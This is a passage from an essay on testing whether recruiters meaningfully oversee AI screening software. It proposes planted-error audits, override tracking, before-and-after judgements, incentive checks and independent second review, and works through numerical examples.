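Child protection agencies also get more feedback on the families they decide not to investigate than employers get on the applicants they reject. Children in the Colorado trial were the subject of 2.2 reports on average within 17 months, so a team that wrongly decides not to investigate a family may well get another report about it. Investigators visit the other families and record what they find. This feedback is slow and incomplete, and it does not always reach the person who made the decision, but employers rarely get even this much.

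Training matters mainly because staff need to be able to do the work without the software. Allegheny's workers had already done it that way when the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after such a tool is in place would correct its errors as well as Allegheny's workers did. The recruiter who feared she couldn't work without ChatGPT gives reason to doubt that they would. Caseworkers in Douglas County had three hours of instruction about their tool and still didn't know what its scores meant, so a short course for recruiters is unlikely to be enough.

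Officials' decisions are not always easier to appeal than recruiters'. Polish jobseekers had no way to contest their profiles. Catalan prisoners would find it very difficult to challenge a rating, because judges treat the prison administration, not the software, as the decision-maker. Employers could likewise argue that any rejection a recruiter confirmed was the recruiter's decision.

In the public sector, outsiders can challenge a whole system. Panoptykon obtained Poland's scoring rules by arguing that they were public information, and the government abandoned profiling after losing in the Constitutional Tribunal. Private employers rarely have to disclose their software's rules, so errors that their recruiters miss are less likely to come to light.

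## How to test whether a recruitment team meets the conditions

Outsiders rarely learn of the mistakes that private recruiters miss, so an employer, or a regulator that inspects one, has to look for them. Testing each of the four conditions separately helps, because a team can meet three and still let most errors through.

| Condition | Test | Result that suggests failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Follow overrides through to the invitations | Applicants whom recruiters moved up still get rejected automatically |
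| Epistemic access | Plant known errors among sound recommendations | Rested recruiters with plenty of time miss the errors or override sound advice |
| Self-control | Record review times, and compare judgements made before and after the score appears | Recruiters give up correct judgements when the score disagrees |
| Fitting intentions | Examine targets, pay and the reasons for overrides | Recruiters lose money or standing when they reopen a list |

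### Following an override to the invitation

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. One of its checks for human oversight is whether an operator can take control of the system at any time. A recruitment team needs to pass this check, but passing it doesn't prove that overriding the system changes who gets an interview.

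A better test is to list last month's overrides and check what happened after each one. Suppose recruiters moved 20 applicants up the ranking. An auditor can find out whether the hiring manager saw the new order, whether the software had already emailed a rejection, and whether the applicant was invited to an interview. If managers saw every change and invited 11 of the 20, the overrides had an effect. If the software had already rejected 15 of them, most of the overrides came too late.

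This misses overrides that nobody attempted because the screen didn't allow them or a manager discouraged them. The auditor could also enter a fictional applicant with a low score and ask a recruiter to get that person an interview. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests asking how reviewers can go against the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. Correcting the data would help the nurse if the software had recorded her career break as missing information.

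An employer can also rehearse stopping the whole system by asking the person with that authority to halt the ranking and timing how long rejections keep going out. Some people have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS (2025) notes that it had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

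### Planting known errors

An employer can test whether recruiters recognise errors by planting some in their work. It takes applications for jobs it has already filled, asks two experienced recruiters to assess them separately without scores, and keeps the ones on which they agree. It then attaches wrong recommendations to some of these applications and mixes them into the team's work. Airport security similarly inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted them.

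The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this does not affect individuals or make operators perform worse. In hiring, this means test applicants must not take interview places from real applicants.

Suppose a team of five recruiters reviews 160 test applications each, 800 in total. Forty of the recommendations are wrong, and the team catches 26 of them, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with this result, is about 50% to 78%. An employer that required recruiters to catch 80% of errors could conclude that the team probably falls short, because a team that really caught 80% would do this badly in only about one test in 50. But the employer could not tell whether the team catches half of such errors or three-quarters.

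The test measures each recruiter much less precisely, because each saw only eight errors. A recruiter who caught four of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%, so the employer should not use the test to rank its staff.

The 65% is also an average over the kinds of error the employer chose to plant. If half were transcription errors and half were misjudged career breaks, the team might have caught 18 of the 20 transcription errors but only eight of the misjudged career breaks. It would then probably miss a mistake about the nurse's career break. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the planted kinds. The test cannot show how the team would handle kinds of error nobody thought of.

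Some errors are also much easier to spot than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An employer could therefore get a flattering result by planting only large errors.

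The share of wrong recommendations matters too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) explains that people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If half the test recommendations were wrong, recruiters would soon become alert and might do better than in ordinary work. Only 5% are wrong in the example, which should make the test more realistic.

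### Why false alarms count

A team that overrode every recommendation would catch all 40 errors, so the employer also has to count how many of the 760 sound recommendations the team overrode. Suppose it overrode only 38, or 5%. It would still have introduced more errors than the 26 it corrected. Together with the 14 errors it missed, that makes 52 wrong decisions, compared with 40 without review.

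If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the team does more good than harm only if it overrides fewer than 26 of the sound recommendations, or about 3.4%. Measuring such a low rate requires many sound recommendations. If the test had only 100 and the team overrode two, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 7%, so the team could be improving the decisions or making them worse. Gan and Gan also find that when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty about people's sensitivity (d′) comes from the sound cases. In their example, using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d′ from about 0.25 to 0.16.

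The 65% also leaves out applicants who never reach a recruiter. If the software rejected another 40 suitable test applicants before anyone saw them, the team would have caught 26 of the 80 errors, or about a third.

### Fatigue and the influence of the score

The employer can separate lapses of attention from gaps in knowledge by repeating the planted-error test when the recruiters are rested and have ten minutes for each application. If the team catches 36 of 40 errors instead of 26, its workload or habits probably caused the earlier lapses. Comparing the first and last hours of an ordinary day would show whether fatigue contributes.

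Review times are easy to collect from the software's logs, but only very short ones are much use as evidence. Nobody can read a three-page CV in four seconds. A recruiter who has an application open for ten minutes may be reading it or doing something else. Also, in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who checked more after a warning did not choose better applicants.

A more informative test is to have the recruiter record her own judgement before she sees the software's recommendation. The EDPS suggests this as a way to detect automation bias. Suppose she judges 100 applications and the software is wrong about 20 of them.

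| | Correct at first | Correct after seeing the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (80 applications) | 60 | 72 |
| Software wrong (20 applications) | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 75 | 78 |

The recruiter seems to benefit from the software, because her accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, but the software alone would have been right 80% of the time. She also gave up nine correct judgements because the software disagreed. Her final decisions would show that she let 14 of the software's errors through, but not that she had originally judged nine of those applicants correctly.

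Recording a first judgement can also make people defend it, so the employer could show the score immediately for a random half of the applications and later for the rest, then compare the final decisions.

Gan and Gan also provide a benchmark for what a person and a tool should achieve together. If they draw on independent evidence and the person makes full use of the tool's, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

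d′(together)² = d′(person)² + d′(tool)²

The same formula can apply to telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. If a recruiter alone has a d′ of 1.2 and the software has 1.6, together they should reach 2.0, because 1.2² + 1.6² = 2.0². If she reaches only 1.6 with the software's help, she is adding nothing to it. She may be deferring to the score or relying on the same evidence as the software, and the before-and-after comparison can help the employer tell which. The benchmark also requires the software to give a graded score, because a pass or fail leaves out some of its evidence.

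Employers should repeat these tests because skills can fade, and a recruiter who passed an unaided test two years ago may not pass it now. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.

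### Targets, pay and reasons for overrides

An employer can assess recruiters' intentions indirectly, by working out what they gain or lose by acting on an error. An auditor could read the targets and bonus rules, then check what happened to the recruiters who reopened the most shortlists. If the target for filling a post is 28 days, and these recruiters took 31 and lost their bonuses, the bonus scheme discourages recruiters from acting on errors.

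The EDPS checklist suggests setting performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and how often people override the system. Error detection is a sensible indicator if the employer also counts false alarms. The override rate is a bad indicator because recruiters could meet a target by overriding the system at random.

The reasons recruiters give for overriding the software can reveal double standards. Suppose the software recommends 60 candidates with career breaks, 40 women and 20 men, and a recruiter cites the break to reject 12 of the women (30%) and two of the men (10%). The numbers are too small to prove bias, but they justify a closer look at the 14 decisions.

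After a planted-error test, the employer can also ask recruiters, in an anonymous survey, whether they noticed the errors they let through. Someone who noticed an error and left it probably lacked the power or the motivation to correct it. People may be reluctant to admit this, but a third of the Polish advisers said they usually or always left profiles they thought were wrong.

### Checklists and outcome tests

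*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets legal requirements. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that there is a stop button or that the overseer has had adequate training. In an empirical test, researchers have overseers work with the system for a set time and measure whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

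Checklists are cheap and simple, but an auditor could keep adding questions indefinitely, such as what skills each overseer has or how long a shift can last. Empirical tests need people with expertise in psychology or similar fields. Their results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear whether an employer should repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff.

Neither method can determine which standard of fairness to use. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, organisations could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. An employer can make such justifications harder by writing down the required catch rate and the acceptable false alarm rate before the test.

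Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a team that approves the AI's recommendations without reviewing them can still clearly pass a checklist, with full training records and a working stop button. It would be better to select some employers for testing at random and others because they reject many applicants.

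A checklist can include outcome tests. One item on the EDPS checklist is whether organisations measure how accurately and quickly operators respond to planted anomalies. But an organisation could tick this box even if its operators missed every anomaly. The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The checklist would also need some changes for hiring, since one of its recommendations is that people do no other tasks while overseeing a system. A recruiter who uses the software and oversees it at the same time cannot follow that advice.

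### Proof of results or proof of process

Regulators could demand proof that oversight catches errors, or only proof that the employer took sensible steps. Green favours proof of results, since he wants agencies to have experimental evidence before they rely on human oversight. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, wants organisations to publish the results of such tests. The EDPS calls for standard measures of performance and warns that oversight could otherwise become a formality.

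Requiring results raises practical objections. A small employer with 120 applicants a year and software that is wrong 5% of the time will see only about six wrong recommendations a year, too few to measure how well its recruiters catch them. It could plant more errors, but may not have the staff to prepare a good test. Chance also affects the results, since a team that catches 80% of errors on average will catch fewer than 30 out of 40 in about one test in six. The right amount of oversight also varies with the circumstances, which is why the Dutch Data Protection Authority says its guidance is not a checklist.

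These objections are good reasons to treat small employers differently, but not to exempt large ones. A company that rejects thousands of people a year can afford a proper test, and a regulator or independent body should choose the planted errors so that the company cannot pick easy ones. For small employers, the software provider could run a shared test. If 200 customers each reviewed five planted errors, the 1,000 results would show whether recruiters can generally catch errors with that software, though not whether any particular customer's recruiters do. Each small employer could then provide only a few pieces of evidence that are hard to fake, such as a record of what happened after each override.

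Gan and Gan describe American rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass an annual operating test. Operators who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Gan and Gan suggest combining regular practice and testing in the same way for people who check automated work. A version for recruiters need not take much time. Judging 40 applications without scores each quarter, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes.

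### A hiring process on paper

Before testing anyone, an employer can look for gaps by writing down who is supposed to do what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that covers the task, the oversight and the process that overseers follow. They tried it out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In their hiring case, software scores applicants from transcripts of video answers.

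The task part lists the goal (assessing how well applicants fit the job), the main risk (unfair discrimination) and two measurable outcomes (time to hire and how well the people hired perform). The hiring manager, who reports to a group leader, must keep the process lawful but also finish it quickly. This suggests a problem with intentions, because the employer measures speed but not unfair rejections.

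The oversight part divides the work between the hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers. According to this part, a weakness of the manager's role is that, with many applicants and little time, the manager may not notice an unsuitable score.

The process part is the vaguest. All the overseers use their training, duties and discretion to decide whether to intervene, and they document problems by reporting them to each other. No rule sets a transcription error rate above which the manager must ignore the score, or a gap between groups at which someone must stop the software.

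The technician and a compliance officer could easily each leave a problem to the other, although Gaube and colleagues do not say which two overseers might do this. Suppose the technician notices that the scores of non-native speakers have dropped by five points, reports it and assumes that the compliance officer will act. The compliance officer reads the report, takes the drop for a technical fault and waits for the technician to fix it. Meanwhile, the software keeps scoring applicants, although either of them could stop it.

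The employer could prevent this with a rule that the technician must stop the scoring on the day the gap reaches five points, and that only the compliance officer may restart it. If both then do nothing, the software stays off. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a group of experts discussing job-matching software found it hard to define a "safe state" for a system that does not work in real time. For hiring, it could reasonably mean that the employer sends no rejections based on the scores until someone has decided whether the scores are sound.

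The template also has a place for the measurable results of oversight, such as lower error rates, but the hiring case gives none. An employer could put the results of its planted-error tests there.

### When a second person helps

If one person catches 70% of errors, two people working independently should together catch 91%, because both would miss only 9% (30% of 30%). But each may make less effort because the other is there. If each catches only 45%, together they catch about 70%, no more than one person who takes full responsibility would catch alone.

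Cymek tested this in two laboratory experiments in which people searched images similar to mammograms for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither made less effort. When the marks were visible, the second person spent significantly less time searching. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people who worked alone. Some earlier studies, in which two people monitored an automated system at the same time, had found no advantage for pairs.

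A second recruiter should therefore judge an application without seeing what the first one decided. The EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for high-impact decisions, with a record of how often they disagree and a procedure for resolving disagreements. Doing this for every applicant would be expensive, but an employer could do it for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. Each reviewer should also know exactly what her job is. Overseers in the grading workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* said they needed four things, including a clear understanding of their role.

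### Dividing the work

A recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot detect several kinds of error, so other people need to look for them.

| Person | Examines | Can catch | Will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Applications on her screen | Misjudged individuals | Gaps between groups, and applicants she never sees |
| Analyst | Selection rates by group | Gaps between groups, given enough applicants | Most individual errors |
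| Second recruiter | A random sample of rejections | Suitable people the software screened out | Errors outside the sample |
| Separate overseer | Overrides, test results and reports from the others | Bias or carelessness among recruiters | Problems that nobody measures or reports |

The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. At that rate, a second recruiter would read 85 of the 850 rejections in the earlier example.

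The EDPS warns that sampling normally happens after decisions have taken effect and can leave people outside the sample exposed to errors. An employer can reduce both problems by holding back all rejections until someone has read the sample and searched the other applications for similar mistakes.

The separate overseer should have the authority to stop the software and no responsibility for filling vacancies quickly. In a small company, the overseer might have to come from another department. The overseer must also receive the analyst's figures and the sample results in time to act on them.

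This leaves each recruiter with a smaller job that she can realistically do. She reads the applications she receives, forms her own view, overrides recommendations she has good reason to think are wrong, and reports anything that looks like a pattern. She should not have to answer for a gap between groups that takes more than 700 applicants to detect, or for a nurse whose application never reached her. But if the recruiter can see the nurse's career history and has time to read it, she is probably the only person who can correct the ranking before the invitations go out.
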